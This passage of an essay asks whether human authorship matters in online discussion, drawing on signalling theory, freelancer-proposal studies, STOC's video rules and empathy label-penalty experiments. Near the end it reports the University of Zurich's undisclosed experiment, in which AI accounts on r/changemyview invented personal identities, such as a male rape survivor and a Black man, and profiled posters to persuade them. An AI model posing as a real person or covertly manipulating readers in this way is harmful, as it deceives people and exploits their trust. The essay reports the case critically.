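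Anonymity is a bigger threat to the testimony view, because so much online discussion is anonymous. Goldberg (2013) argues in *Anonymous Assertions* that when authors hide who they are, they give a weaker assurance that they know what they are talking about. Readers know little about the author's background or motives, and the author has less to fear from being wrong. Frost-Arnold describes the related worry that anonymity makes lying easy and real-world punishment difficult. On this reasoning, an anonymous person's Reddit post might be worth little more as testimony than a generated one.

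Goldberg's definition of anonymity covers people who post under a pseudonym that nobody can connect to them. But a pseudonym used for ten years has a record that readers can look up and its owner can damage. A throwaway account has no such record, and people often use one to say things they would be ashamed to say under their usual name. Their assurance is weak because nobody can hold them to it. Their posts can still be evidence, since a patient who posts once from a throwaway account has still taken the drug. However, readers have less to go on when deciding whether to believe them.

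An AI agent with a lasting identity would have the opposite strengths. If it had posted from the same labelled account for two years, remembered its earlier posts, answered questions, linked to its sources and withdrawn its mistakes, readers could track its reliability better than they can track most people's. It could even give some first-hand reports, such as that it ran a program and the program crashed. On the evidence account, readers would have good reason to believe it.

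It is less clear whether the agent could give an assurance. Moran describes a speaker's assurance as free, and people disagree about whether an AI system does anything freely. Penalties such as lost votes may not make an agent careful either, because it might not be sensitive to them. Goldberg points out that social pressure makes speakers careful only if they know about the consequences, and readers can count on that pressure only if they think the speaker is sensitive to it.

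The agent's record could also mislead readers, because a company can replace the model behind an account overnight, and two years of good answers from the old model are a poor guide to the new one's answers. The company could promise to take responsibility for whatever the agent posts, as an airport does for its announcements. That would help a reader who wanted someone to hold responsible for a mistake, but not a reader who wanted to hear from someone who had taken the drug.

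## The view that writing shows effort and knowledge

People on Hacker News often complain that generated comments break an old, unspoken agreement between writers and readers. A comment used to take longer to write than to read, so readers could assume its author thought it was worth the effort. With a text generator, an author can spend less time producing a comment than readers spend reading it.

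Brooks (2026) describes a friend who tutors high-school students and sends their parents weekly progress reports. One parent replied with a 3,000-word email that looked like ChatGPT's work, with section headings and the son's name in bold every time. It almost certainly took seconds to generate, but would take about twelve minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Brooks thinks that writing is losing its "proof-of-work function". In computing, a proof of work is a calculation that a machine has to do before, for example, sending an email. One calculation takes a trivial amount of computing, but a spammer would have to do a million of them.

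The computer company Oxide's guidance on LLMs describes a "social contract" in which readers presume that the writer has made the greater intellectual effort. Bryan Cantrill, who wrote the guidance, explains in a passage reproduced in *Bryan Cantrill on LLMs for Writing* that readers who get stuck on a difficult idea have a reason to keep trying, because they can assume that the writer understood it. If a generator wrote the text, its supposed writer may not even have read it. In *The revolt of the reader*, Cantrill (2026) adds that nobody should have to labour over a sentence that the writer didn't work to create.

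Complaints about generated text are partly about fairness and partly about information. When a retired plumber answers in two minutes a question that would take anyone else a day, nobody objects that it was too easy for him. His readers care that he knows about boilers, and a good answer used to be decent evidence that he did. In *The social contract of writing*, however, the anger persists even when the text is correct and properly researched, so it can't be about missing knowledge. It has more to do with effort as a sign of care.

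### Why a costly post can be informative

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an act can reveal a quality that other people can't observe, if people who lack the quality find the act too hard to be worthwhile. Economists call such an act a costly signal. Employers, for example, can't see how able a job applicant is, but they can see a degree, and studying is harder for less able people. If a degree takes those people more effort than the higher wage it brings is worth to them, only able people will get one. Employers can then treat a degree as evidence of ability even if the courses teach nothing useful.

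The same reasoning applies to a forum. Suppose someone asks whether a crack in a wall is dangerous. A surveyor could write a good reply in 15 minutes, while someone who knows nothing about buildings would need an hour of research to write one as good. Either of them would spend up to 20 minutes on a reply to have it read. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the signal works and how it fails.

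| Minutes | Informed author | Uninformed author |
|---|---|---|
| Value of being read | 20 | 20 |
| Cost of a considered post without a generator | 15 | 60 |
| Net gain from posting | 5 | −40 |
| Cost of a post that looks the same, with a generator | 1 | 1 |
| Net gain from posting, if people read it | 19 | 19 |

When no text generators are available, only informed people write considered posts. A reader who spends 4 minutes on one gets something worth 10 minutes, a net gain of 6 minutes. The reader doesn't need to know anything about the author.

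With a generator, posting takes so little effort that everybody can do it, informed or not. Suppose 30% of authors are informed, their posts are each worth 10 minutes of a reader's time, and the other posts are worth nothing. A post is then worth 3 minutes on average but takes 4 minutes to read, so the reader stops reading. Reading would be worthwhile again only if more than 40% of authors were informed.

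The surveyor also loses, because readers can't tell which three posts in ten are still worth reading. Even if the surveyor spends 15 minutes writing a post by hand, it looks like all the others and goes unread too.

The signal depends on the post taking the uninformed author longer than the surveyor, not on effort alone. If a considered post took everybody 15 minutes, everybody would write one and readers couldn't tell who was informed. A tool can also save effort without destroying the signal. If a grammar checker saved both authors a third of their time, the surveyor would need 10 minutes and the uninformed author 40, which is still too long for a reward worth 20 minutes.

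The example assumes that being read is worth the same to everyone, which is open to challenge. A man who believes he has disproved relativity may happily spend a month writing it up. Forums had plenty of long, laborious and mistaken posts before text generators existed, so writing was already only a rough guide to knowledge.

The other assumption is that an uninformed person's generated post is worthless. If it were worth even 2 minutes to the reader, the expected gain would rise from 3 to 4.4 minutes, and reading would be worthwhile again. This is realistic for many general questions with current models. But a reader who wants a generator's answer can ask a generator directly, in less time than it takes to find the thread. A generated post is worth reading on a forum only if it contains something the reader's own prompt wouldn't have produced, such as the surveyor's judgement about which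 cracks matter.

### What happened to job proposals

Hiring provides the best evidence on whether text generators weaken writing as a signal, because employers' choices leave records. On Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short online jobs, clients describe a task and freelancers reply with a price and a written proposal. In April 2023 the site gave paying members a button that generates a proposal from the job description and the freelancer's profile. Clients can't see who used it.

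Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, which attracted about 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. To measure how well proposals fitted their jobs, they used Meta's language model Llama 4 Maverick to score them from 0 to 2 on nine criteria. Five criteria concerned tailoring, such as whether the freelancer had read the details and understood the task's complexity. A stock letter could also meet the other four, such as clear English and evidence of experience.

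Tailoring counted double, but a proposal scored zero for it if it was nearly identical to another by the same freelancer. On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

Before ChatGPT came out, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average) improved a freelancer's chance of getting the job as much as lowering the bid by $26. Clients had no use for the proposals themselves, so they were presumably inferring something about the people who wrote them. This was reasonable, because freelancers who spent longer on an application wrote better-tailored proposals and were also more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. They spent only about a minute and a half on average, but even that little effort can be informative if careless applicants won't make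 it.

Clients especially valued proposals tailored to their jobs. Galdin and Silbert found no reliable sign that clients would pay more for a proposal that did well only on the four general criteria. Polished English seems to have mattered less than evidence that the freelancer had thought about the client's job.

By the spring of 2024, the benefit of a proposal one standard deviation better had fallen from $25.67 to $14.85. Clients were still paying something for better proposals, even though these no longer predicted five-star work. Among proposals written with the site's generator, the ones that took longer scored lower. Scores varied more than before, so clients could still tell proposals apart, but the differences had little to do with effort. The time a freelancer spent on an application still predicted good work, but clients could no longer infer that time from the proposal.

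Galdin and Silbert then fitted an economic model to the data from before ChatGPT and used it to simulate hiring without proposals, as if proposals revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, clients hire the ablest fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able freelancers tend to have higher costs, so they lose to cheaper rivals when they can't show that they are better. Real clients still gave proposals some weight in 2024, so the actual change by then may have been smaller.

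Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined 5.8 million applications for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs from the eight months around the launch of the site's generator. They measured tailoring more simply, by comparing the words in each proposal with those in the job description and giving unusual words more weight. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private chats that clients start with applicants) weakened by 52%.

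The link weakened by 70% among proposals written with the site's tool and by 36% among the rest. Freelancers who did their own tailoring therefore seem to have lost some of the benefit, as the surveyor does in the forum example. However, some freelancers who didn't use the site's tool may have used ChatGPT instead, which the site's data wouldn't show. Clients who had hired on the site in the previous three months discounted tailoring the most, with the link weakening by about half for them and by just over a quarter for other clients.

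Clients turned to work histories instead. The link between callbacks and a freelancer's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, grew by 22%, but reputation did not matter more in the final hiring decision. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs filled or completed, or in pay. Wages fall by 5% in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, but there proposals lose all their value, whereas Cui and colleagues observed only the first few months of a partial decline. Clients may also have hired different people even though the totals stayed the same.

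It is unclear how well work histories can substitute for proposals. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything else clients can see about a freelancer, including reputation, accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the ability that proposals used to reveal. Reputation predicted five-star work before and after ChatGPT, but it seems to measure something different. A freelancer with fifty good reviews is probably reliable, but the reviews don't show whether that person has understood the job on offer.

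Not all writing help has this effect. Cui and colleagues cite an experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton in which a non-generative writing tool, which mainly corrected spelling and grammar, helped more job seekers get hired without making employers less satisfied. The result fits the finding that clients cared little about polish, and it supports those who want forums to tolerate light editing.

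People who use a generator can also put effort into the result. More than three-quarters of the generated proposals went out within a minute of the click, but some freelancers spent much longer revising them. When the same freelancer spent about three minutes more on a draft, the chance of an offer was higher by two-thirds of the average chance. Cui and colleagues caution that editing may not be the cause, since people may work harder on applications for jobs that suit them. Still, someone who uses a generator to rework a dictated draft, as Neel Nanda does, may put more thought into a post than many people who type their own. But readers can't easily distinguish such a post from one that took thirty seconds.

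### How far forums resemble a job market

A reader opening a busy thread, like a client with many proposals, has more text than they can read carefully and can't see how much work went into it. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterward. Freelancer.com limits each member's monthly applications, but someone with a generator can post hundreds of comments on a forum unless its moderators or software intervene.

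But unlike a proposal, which is useful only as evidence about the person who wrote it, a post can be useful in itself. Losing the signal should therefore do the least harm where readers can check a post for themselves, and the most where they need someone's judgement, such as on whether to take a settlement or wait for the trial.

Clients also have money at stake and soon find out whether the work was good, while forum readers rarely get such clear feedback. Someone who follows a stranger's pension advice may not discover for twenty years that it was wrong, and by then may have forgotten who gave it. If experience on Freelancer.com helped clients notice that proposals had become less informative, forum readers may take longer to notice the same about posts.

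Another difference is that clients in the simulation end up about as well off as before because they pay less for the weaker work. A forum has no price that can fall when posts get worse, so readers waste more time or leave.

Reputation is also often less informative in online discussion. A freelancer's profile shows completed jobs and reviews from paying clients. A Reddit account shows votes, often from people who knew no more about the subject than the person asking, and anyone can start again under a new name. Cui and colleagues warn that the loss of written signals could do more harm in settings without good track records, such as first-time job seeking and college admissions. The same concern applies to many forums, which also lack good track records.

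Finally, plenty of discussion, such as joking or saying which film one liked, has nothing to do with showing knowledge. The percentages from Freelancer.com therefore can't be applied to forums, but the site does show how quickly people can stop trusting a kind of writing they had found useful. The same could easily happen with advice from strangers, where readers relied on a considered reply as a sign of a knowledgeable author.

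### What can replace prose

If readers valued human writing only because it helped them find informed people, another way of finding them would do just as well. Suppose that readers in the forum example could check in one minute whether an author was informed. They would check every post and read the 30% that passed, gaining 6 minutes from each one they read. That averages 1.8 minutes per post checked, or 0.8 after subtracting the minute spent checking, so the forum would be worth using again. Informed authors would gain 19 minutes instead of the original 5, because they could use a generator to write their posts.

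On this reasoning, the time people used to spend composing posts was partly wasted, like years spent on a degree that teaches nothing. But writing often teaches the writer something. People discover gaps in their understanding when they try to explain something, and the surveyor may realise halfway through a reply that the answer depends on the type of soil. An author who skips the writing may therefore be less informed. Still, the reasoning does show that if human authorship is valuable only as a signal, it can lose that value to a better signal.

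**Track record.** Readers can look at who wrote a post before deciding whether to read it. In *keep them short*, brandur used to read any long blog post that someone recommended, but now starts skimming after two paragraphs unless brandur already trusts the author not to use LLMs. A good record takes years to build, but checking a name takes a second, well within the 1.8 minutes that the forum's readers have.

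Judging writers by their record puts newcomers at a disadvantage. If a surveyor joins the forum today and writes an excellent first reply, experienced readers may scroll past it because the surveyor has no record, and without readers the surveyor can't build one. Cui and colleagues raise the same concern about freelancers entering the market.

Generators can also make a track record easier to acquire. Someone can build up an account's votes for months by posting agreeable generated comments, then use or sell the reputation. Posts from before ChatGPT's release are harder to fake, but nobody can create more of them now.

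An author who understands a subject can usually talk about it without preparation, so a live explanation can test understanding. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted a version of this test for its 2027 meeting. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to produce a paper on an important open problem without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The committee worried that speakers wouldn't be able to answer basic questions about their own papers.

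Every submission must therefore include a video of an author explaining the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes, with at least one listed author visible. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides or edit the recording, but a person has to give the talk. The conference treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

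The video works much like the signal in Spence's model, because it takes less effort from someone who already understands the proof. A researcher who has spent months on a proof can explain it in an afternoon, while someone who got it from a generator last week would first have to learn what it means. The possibility that a reviewer will watch the video may deter the second person, even if no reviewer does.

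STOC uses the video to check whether authors understand their paper, not whether a person wrote it. Authors may use LLMs throughout, although STOC's call for papers requires them to disclose any substantial use. The committee has in effect stopped treating prose as evidence of understanding. It has also ended anonymous submission, partly because authors "should be willing to stand behind their work", a concern shared by people who value posts as testimony.

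A recording is weaker evidence than a conversation, since an author can rehearse a generated script and nobody can interrupt with a question. The new rules also limit each author to five papers, but the public list for 2027 still has 1,665, about double the number in each of the two previous years. The committee describes the rules as experiments. It had expected between 1,200 and 1,600 papers, or perhaps many more without the rules, so the rules may still have held the number down.

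A half-hour video makes sense for a paper that reviewers may study for days, but it would be absurd for a forum comment. Forum users can ask a follow-up question instead. For example, someone advised to underpin a wall can describe the soil and see whether the advice changes. But an uninformed poster can give that question to a generator too and paste in the reply. A voice call would make this harder, though a quick reader could still recite generated answers from a screen. It would also take away people's anonymity and exclude those who use text forums because they find live conversation difficult.

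**Detail that is hard to fake.** Vivid detail used to suggest that a writer had been there, but a generator can easily invent a wet Tuesday and a rude receptionist. Detail is still a good signal when an uninformed person would struggle to get it right and the reader can easily check it. Suppose someone can't open a washing machine, and a reply mentions a screw hidden behind the detergent drawer. The owner can check by pulling out the drawer. Somebody who has repaired that model already knows about the screw, but anyone else would need to find a manual or risk an embarrassing guess. A generator may also produce this detail, in which case the owner can still open the machine.

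Data and code can serve the same purpose. A member who claims that one battery lasts longer than another can post the measurements, and others can repeat the test. Photographs were once good evidence too, but image generators have made them easy to fake. A recording of the author's keystrokes would be even weaker evidence of knowledge, because people can retype generated text. None of this evidence helps much with claims about private experiences, such as a patient's nightmares.

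Authors who can't offer any of these signals can at least take up less of the reader's time. brandur calls it an "unforgivable asymmetry" when a post takes 30 seconds to prompt and 10 minutes to read, but doesn't much mind if prompting and skimming take 15 seconds each. Shorter reading times also help in the forum example, where readers who can't tell informed authors from uninformed ones lose a minute on average for each 4-minute post. If the same advice took 2 minutes to read, they would gain a minute on average, even though seven posts in ten would still be worthless.

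## The view that people come to discussion for other people

Track records, live explanations and shorter posts can help readers find reliable information, but they offer little to someone who came to a forum to talk to people. A commenter on the EA Forum (2026), an effective altruism site, thought that the quality of ideas and reasoning was only half of what mattered there, and that the other half was "the mingling of our minds".

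This commenter did not mind if a generator did most of the research and structuring, as long as a person wrote the words. Votes could deal with bad research, but readers couldn't learn from them whose words they were reading. The commenter therefore claimed a right to know "who I'm interacting with". Another member objected that a rule about wording doesn't address bad research. The commenter found this reasonable, but concluded that the two of them disagreed, almost axiomatically, about what matters in a forum.

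Some Hacker News members feel the same. In usefulposter's thread *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans*, a member with dyslexia worried about losing help with grammar. Someone replied that flaws in a person's English don't matter, and that they didn't want to talk to a machine and could no more respect or love one than a rock. Another Hacker News reader skims about a hundred comments a day to keep up with the world, assuming that each author cared or knew enough to write. If bots wrote most of the comments, this reader would be learning about opinions that perhaps nobody held.

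### What the other person adds

Suppose a woman writes on a carers' forum that her father no longer recognises her. She may want somebody to hear about it, to meet someone whose own parent has dementia, to learn how other families decide about care homes, or simply to have people read her story. A generator can write a suitable reply in each case, but what she wants also depends on what other people have done or been through, and the reply can't supply that.

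Someone who posts to be heard needs another person to read her post and care enough to respond. A volunteer who reads it, can't find the right words and asks a generator for help has still heard her.

Meeting someone who has lived through the same thing is valuable even if that person has no information to offer. A woman caring for a relative with dementia might post about it and get a reply from a man whose mother now calls him by her brother's name. He hasn't told her anything about treatment, but she now knows that someone else is in her position. If a text generator invented him, she hasn't found anyone who shares her experience.

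Someone who wants to learn how families choose care homes needs reasons from different families, even if some of them explain theirs badly. Forum members were never a representative sample of the public, but they were at least a sample of real people.

A post can have human readers no matter who writes the replies. A hundred people could read her story without replying, and one of them might phone his own father that evening. But a thread full of generated sympathy could look lively even if no person had read her post.

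None of this strictly requires the other person to write every word. The EA Forum commenter asks for more, partly because they prefer quirky, distinctive voices to generated prose, which they find "samey and boring". Better style might resolve that complaint, but not the complaint that an AI stands between two people.

### The same kind of reply under two labels

Researchers can test whether people value a human source by keeping the replies the same and changing who people believe wrote them. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, which reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants described emotional situations and received replies written by a text generator, which the researchers credited to either a person or an AI. People rated the supposedly human replies as more empathic and supportive, and felt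 better after reading them. When readers rate the same text lower because they believe a machine wrote it, the drop is called a label penalty.

Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, describes the original study's method and reports a replication. Participants wrote about a recent emotional experience and then waited 60 seconds, supposedly while an AI or another participant composed a reply. The replies varied because each responded to the participant's own story, but the generator had the same instructions whether the reply was labelled as AI or human.

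| | Rubin and colleagues, first study | Zhao |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 725 | 272 |
| Generator | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Label penalty for empathy (d) | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Label penalty for shared warmth and trust (d) | 0.43 | 0.37 |

The statistic d expresses the gap between the two groups in standard deviations. A d of 0.34 is a modest gap. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who believed a human wrote the reply would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. In Zhao's study, the AI label made good replies seem somewhat less good, but both groups still rated their empathy above 8 out of 10 on average.

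The penalty also depended on what the reply offered. *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's account of work by one of its own labs, reports that Rubin and colleagues had the generator emphasise different parts of empathy. Ratings were almost the same under both labels when replies concentrated on understanding the person's situation, but there was a clear gap when they emphasised sharing the person's feelings or caring about them. Zhao found a similar pattern. This makes sense, because a woman can tell from the text alone whether a reply shows an understanding of what happened to her father, but not whether anyone is sorry about it.

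Rubin and colleagues also found that people who received a supposedly human reply but suspected that AI had helped with it rated it as less empathic and supportive. If the suspicion caused the lower ratings, volunteers who use a generator to find the right words risk seeming less caring. But participants weren't assigned to be suspicious, so some may have found a reply cold for other reasons and then guessed that AI was involved. Zhao saw the same tendency in a much smaller sample but couldn't distinguish it from chance. It is therefore less certain that suspected help lowers ratings than that the AI label does.

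In other studies by the same team, participants could get an immediate reply from an AI or wait for one from a person. According to Nautilus's report on a talk by Anat Perry, the psychologist who led the research, 40% were willing to wait, with waits of up to two years. ScienceBlog's *People Prefer Human Empathy Over AI, Even When Identical* describes the waits as days or even weeks. Those who waited wanted someone who could understand them, share their feelings and perhaps make them less lonely. Those who chose the AI, a majority on Nautilus's figures, mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious, and some wanted to avoid another person's judgement.

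Some participants chose to wait for a person to read their story even though they would get no reply, so they can't have been hoping for better advice or warmer wording. This is the most direct evidence here that people value human readers for their own sake. But the participants were in an experiment and may have been under less pressure than someone posting in the middle of a crisis.

### What a kind reply predicts

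Perry argues that people use empathy to predict how others will treat them. Suppose a woman spends an hour listening to a colleague talk about his divorce. He feels better, and he also learns that she will probably help if he needs somewhere to stay next month. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) describes such empathy as updating a person's expectations about closeness and future commitment. Empathy does this less well when it takes little effort, is automated or is outsourced.

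The reasoning resembles Spence's account of costly signals, with caring in place of ability. Listening for an hour is easier for a colleague who cares about the man than for one who doesn't, so it helps him tell them apart. A generated message wouldn't, because either colleague could send one in ten seconds. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) reports that perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support in experiments that varied the effort of both the storyteller and the person responding. The psychologist Desmond Ong, who worked on the label studies with Perry, gives a similar explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. He thinks empathy builds a relationship in which each person can later turn to the other for help.

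The explanation fits friends, colleagues and small forums with regular members. One person commenting on Retraction Watch's article about the Zurich experiment belongs to a close-knit Reddit group for advice on playing one faction in a 15-year-old video game, and knows many of the members well. A patient answer there is a good sign that the same person will help again. It is harder to see what a reply predicts for someone who posts about a miscarriage from a throwaway account and never logs in again.

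A person could still use replies to predict how the group will behave. If three strangers answer kindly, the person has reason to expect kindness from a fourth and may come back. Generated replies would be misleading here too, because they could make an indifferent community look caring.

Another possibility is that we respond to a stranger's sympathy out of habit. Sympathy usually comes from people we will see again, so we may react as if a stranger's sympathy predicted something even when it doesn't. That would explain why the label mattered in Rubin's studies, where the supposed author was an anonymous participant whom nobody expected to meet. But this explanation is convenient, because it protects Perry's account from the cases that seem to count against it.

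It is harder to explain why some participants waited for a silent reader, since a reader who never replies offers no closeness or commitment. They may have wanted to matter to someone for a few minutes, whatever happened afterwards. An experiment could help settle this by telling some participants that they would talk to the responder again. If people value empathy mainly for what it predicts, the label penalty should be larger for these participants than for those who expect no further contact.

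Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people choose whether to get a caring reply from a human or an AI, then gave them a real reply from that source. People who thought more effort had gone into a reply also found it more empathetic, and in two of the studies this link was reliably stronger for human replies. This supports Perry, but participants also thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans, although they knew which was which. Wenger and colleagues suggest that some may have answered as if the AI were a person. If so, participants were rating how much work the text seemed to have taken, and the link between effort and empathy may show little more than that people like replies that look thorough.

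### Replies without a label

People usually prefer AI-written replies to human ones when they don't know who wrote them. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review by Ong, Perry and two colleagues, describes how people rate AI's wording as more empathic but rate a text lower if they think it came from AI. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites that review's pooled estimate of 0.54 standard deviations in AI's favour, based on 19 results that were all in the same direction. With a difference that large, a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated above a randomly chosen human one roughly 65% of the time.

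Gueorguieva and colleagues found the same preference in their own study of replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. They hired people with a background in psychology to write the human replies, which got an average empathy rating of 3.71. Replies from three language models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20.

The advantage for AI wording seems larger than the label penalty, but the figures come from different experiments, so nobody can simply subtract one from the other. It is better to look at studies in which people saw both kinds of reply with accurate labels. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes one in which people felt equally heard by humans and by AI. Wenger and colleagues found that AI stayed ahead even with its label on, although their participants had picked the human source more often. The size of its lead depended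 heavily on who wrote the human replies:

| Human writers | Situation | AI's lead in empathy (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate research assistants | Imagined | 0.83 |
| Crisis responders and online participants whose replies had scored well | Imagined | 0.18 |
| Online participants | The recipient's own | 0.26 |

Participants rated only replies from the source they had just chosen, so someone who picked the AI may already have been inclined to like its replies. The human writers were research assistants assigned to write sympathetic messages to twenty imaginary sufferers, which makes them a poor stand-in for a widow who answers a post because it reminds her of her first year alone. Wenger and colleagues point out that their results concern strangers and may not hold when the writer and recipient have a relationship.

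Machine replies may do so well because they are an average of good human ones. Mark Thornton, a psychologist interviewed by the Association for Psychological Science, compares them to the average of a crowd's guesses at the weight of a cow at a 1906 livestock fair, which was better than most of the individual guesses. Language models learn from countless people's expressions of sympathy, and averaging removes the clumsy parts. Thornton calls what people get from AI "a synthesis of human empathy".

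The averaging makes generated replies alike. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that most follow one template, restating what the person said, telling them their feelings are valid, and then moving on to information or advice. Versions of this template matched 83 to 90% of the generated replies in their first sample and covered most of the text in each. Human replies varied more, whereas a thread of generated ones would offer the same comfort repeatedly.

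*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) argues for accepting comfort from machines. It asks whether an AI's words help the person who receives them, and sets aside whether the AI can really empathise. People get tired of giving empathy, avoid giving it to strangers and favour members of their own group. ChatGPT showed none of these failings in the four researchers' own informal tests. People also tell virtual agents things they would hide from other people, because they fear judgement less. And viewers can care about a television character they know is fictional, so knowing that sympathy is simulated needn't stop it from helping.

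There is a serious argument for having chatbots reply to people whom nobody answers. In the Thanksgiving threads that Chakraborty and colleagues ran without AI, most participants got no reply, even though the subject was cheerful. Someone who posts about a panic attack at three in the morning may be better off with a chatbot's reply than with none, and people may warm to such support as they get used to it.

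But Inzlicht and colleagues are defending AI that people know to be AI. They call its use without transparency "dishonest and manipulative", so they agree here with the EA Forum commenter. They also leave open whether people feel most cared for when someone has willingly made an effort for them, which is close to Perry's view. And they worry that people who get used to tireless sympathy will find their friends disappointing, or will let AI express concern on their behalf and get worse at expressing it themselves. A forum could have both problems, since its members both write posts and read each other's.

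### The invented people on r/changemyview

Members of support forums often comfort each other by describing something similar that happened to them. Gueorguieva and colleagues collected the top-rated reply of at least 100 words to each of 1,000 Reddit posts, and found that 68.2% of these replies shared personal information or experience. Only 17.2% of the replies by writers hired for the study did so, and none of the replies by the three models did. A model is accurate when it doesn't claim a past, but it then can't offer the kind of personal detail that most of the Reddit replies included.

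In the University of Zurich's experiment on r/changemyview, the text generator's comments included false personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces some of them. An account called flippitjiBBer claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape by an older woman when he was 15. Another account criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man". A third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and to have seen that framing issues as men against women hurts the most vulnerable. For some comments, a second language model guessed the original poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, so that the reply could appeal to them.

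The researchers apologised for breaking the community's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. According to Retraction Watch, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It also described the risks as minimal and declined to prevent publication. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". The researchers then decided not to publish their results.

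Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) quotes the moderators' statement: "People do not come here to discuss their views with AI." *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the comments, lists the community's main concerns as lack of consent, hidden automation, false identities, and the use of people's personal details without permission. The list doesn't include bad writing, and the comments had changed readers' minds.

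One person commenting on Retraction Watch's article asked why it mattered that an AI wrote the comments, since any effect came from the words and Reddit users are pseudonymous. Another said they were willing to change their mind online only because they believed they were talking to a person, and expected to become "unpersuadable" if AI comments became common. They asked whether a bot posing as a single Black parent would reflect what such parents think or only mix together stereotypes about them. Someone reading r/changemyview to understand other people's lives would need to know which, and couldn't tell from the comment.

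The case doesn't isolate the value of human authorship, because so much else was wrong with it. The researchers experimented on people without their consent, and many people would have been just as angry at the lie if paid actors had typed the survivor's story by hand. Whether actors or bots wrote it, the survivor would have been invented, and the part of human authorship that mattered most to readers here was having a real survivor behind the words.

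The bots could have made their arguments without inventing people. The bot in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, which the University of Zurich's political science department helped fund, worked even when people knew it was an AI. A reader persuaded by flippitjiBBer could still accept the comment's main point, that society should take male victims seriously without neglecting women. But the reader would have to stop believing that a man had been through this at 15 and had decided, two decades later, to tell them about it.

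## Whether the preference for human authors guides choices, and whether it lasts

Many readers of r/changemyview were angry that a machine had written to them, but their anger doesn't show what they would give up to avoid machine-written comments. A forum member who prefers human authors can say so in a survey, rate a comment lower when it has an AI label, or wait all evening for a person's answer when a chatbot would reply at once. Waiting is the best evidence of the preference, because survey answers and ratings require no sacrifice.

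### Ratings under an AI label

Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, report 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. Participants read short pieces of creative writing, and the researchers varied the stated author. The penalty for disclosing AI authorship was statistically clear in 14 of the experiments. Ratings fell by 6.2% on average, or 0.24 standard deviations, according to *The authenticity penalty* (2026), a summary for publishers. This drop is somewhat smaller than the penalty for empathy in the first study by Rubin and colleagues.

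The researchers tried many ways to remove the penalty, but none worked reliably. They switched stories from the third person to the first, compared poems with prose, and replaced human characters with animals, aliens and robots. They asked some participants to judge coherence instead of artistry, and had others first read an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities. The penalty was smaller for stories about aliens in one experiment, but not in a follow-up. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture increased the penalty in one experiment, but not in two later ones. Raj described the result to Dolan (2026) as "really sticky" in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*.

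Mentioning a human collaborator did not help either. In the last experiment, participants read prize-winning stories from a competition held between 2018 and 2022. The researchers told some of them that a person had written the story, some that a person had written it using an AI model, and the rest that an AI had written it. Both labels that mentioned AI lowered the story's appeal by almost exactly the same amount. A forum member who admits to tidying a draft with a generator might therefore lose as much goodwill as one who posts a fully generated one. But the researchers didn't tell participants how much the AI had contributed, and readers may have assumed it wrote most of the story.

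Participants' ratings of a story's authenticity accounted for about nine-tenths of the penalty. This explains less than the figure suggests, because participants rated authenticity in the same questionnaire as everything else, and calling a story inauthentic may just be another way of saying that a machine wrote it.

Answers to questions are closer to online discussion than poems are. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* (2025), 846 participants chose between human and generated answers to questions from Quora and Stack Overflow, such as what started the Second World War. The researchers told about half of them which answer was which. Participants preferred the generated answers in both groups, although the paper's full title adds "until they know it's AI". Knowing the source raised the odds of choosing the human answer by only about 12%, and the change was clear only among men.

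Even this small shift is uncertain. The researchers calculated their margin of error by grouping participants by gender, which gives too few groups for the method to be reliable. The generated answers were also longer than the human ones, so they may have seemed more thorough regardless of who or what wrote them. Still, the result suggests that people with a general question will often choose the answer they find more useful, even if they know a machine wrote it.

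### What people give up

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) tested whether lower ratings lead people to offer less. They gave 654 people in the United States a short story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. GPT-4 had written it in the style of Jason Brown, a published author. The researchers led half the participants to believe that Brown had written the story and told the rest that ChatGPT had.

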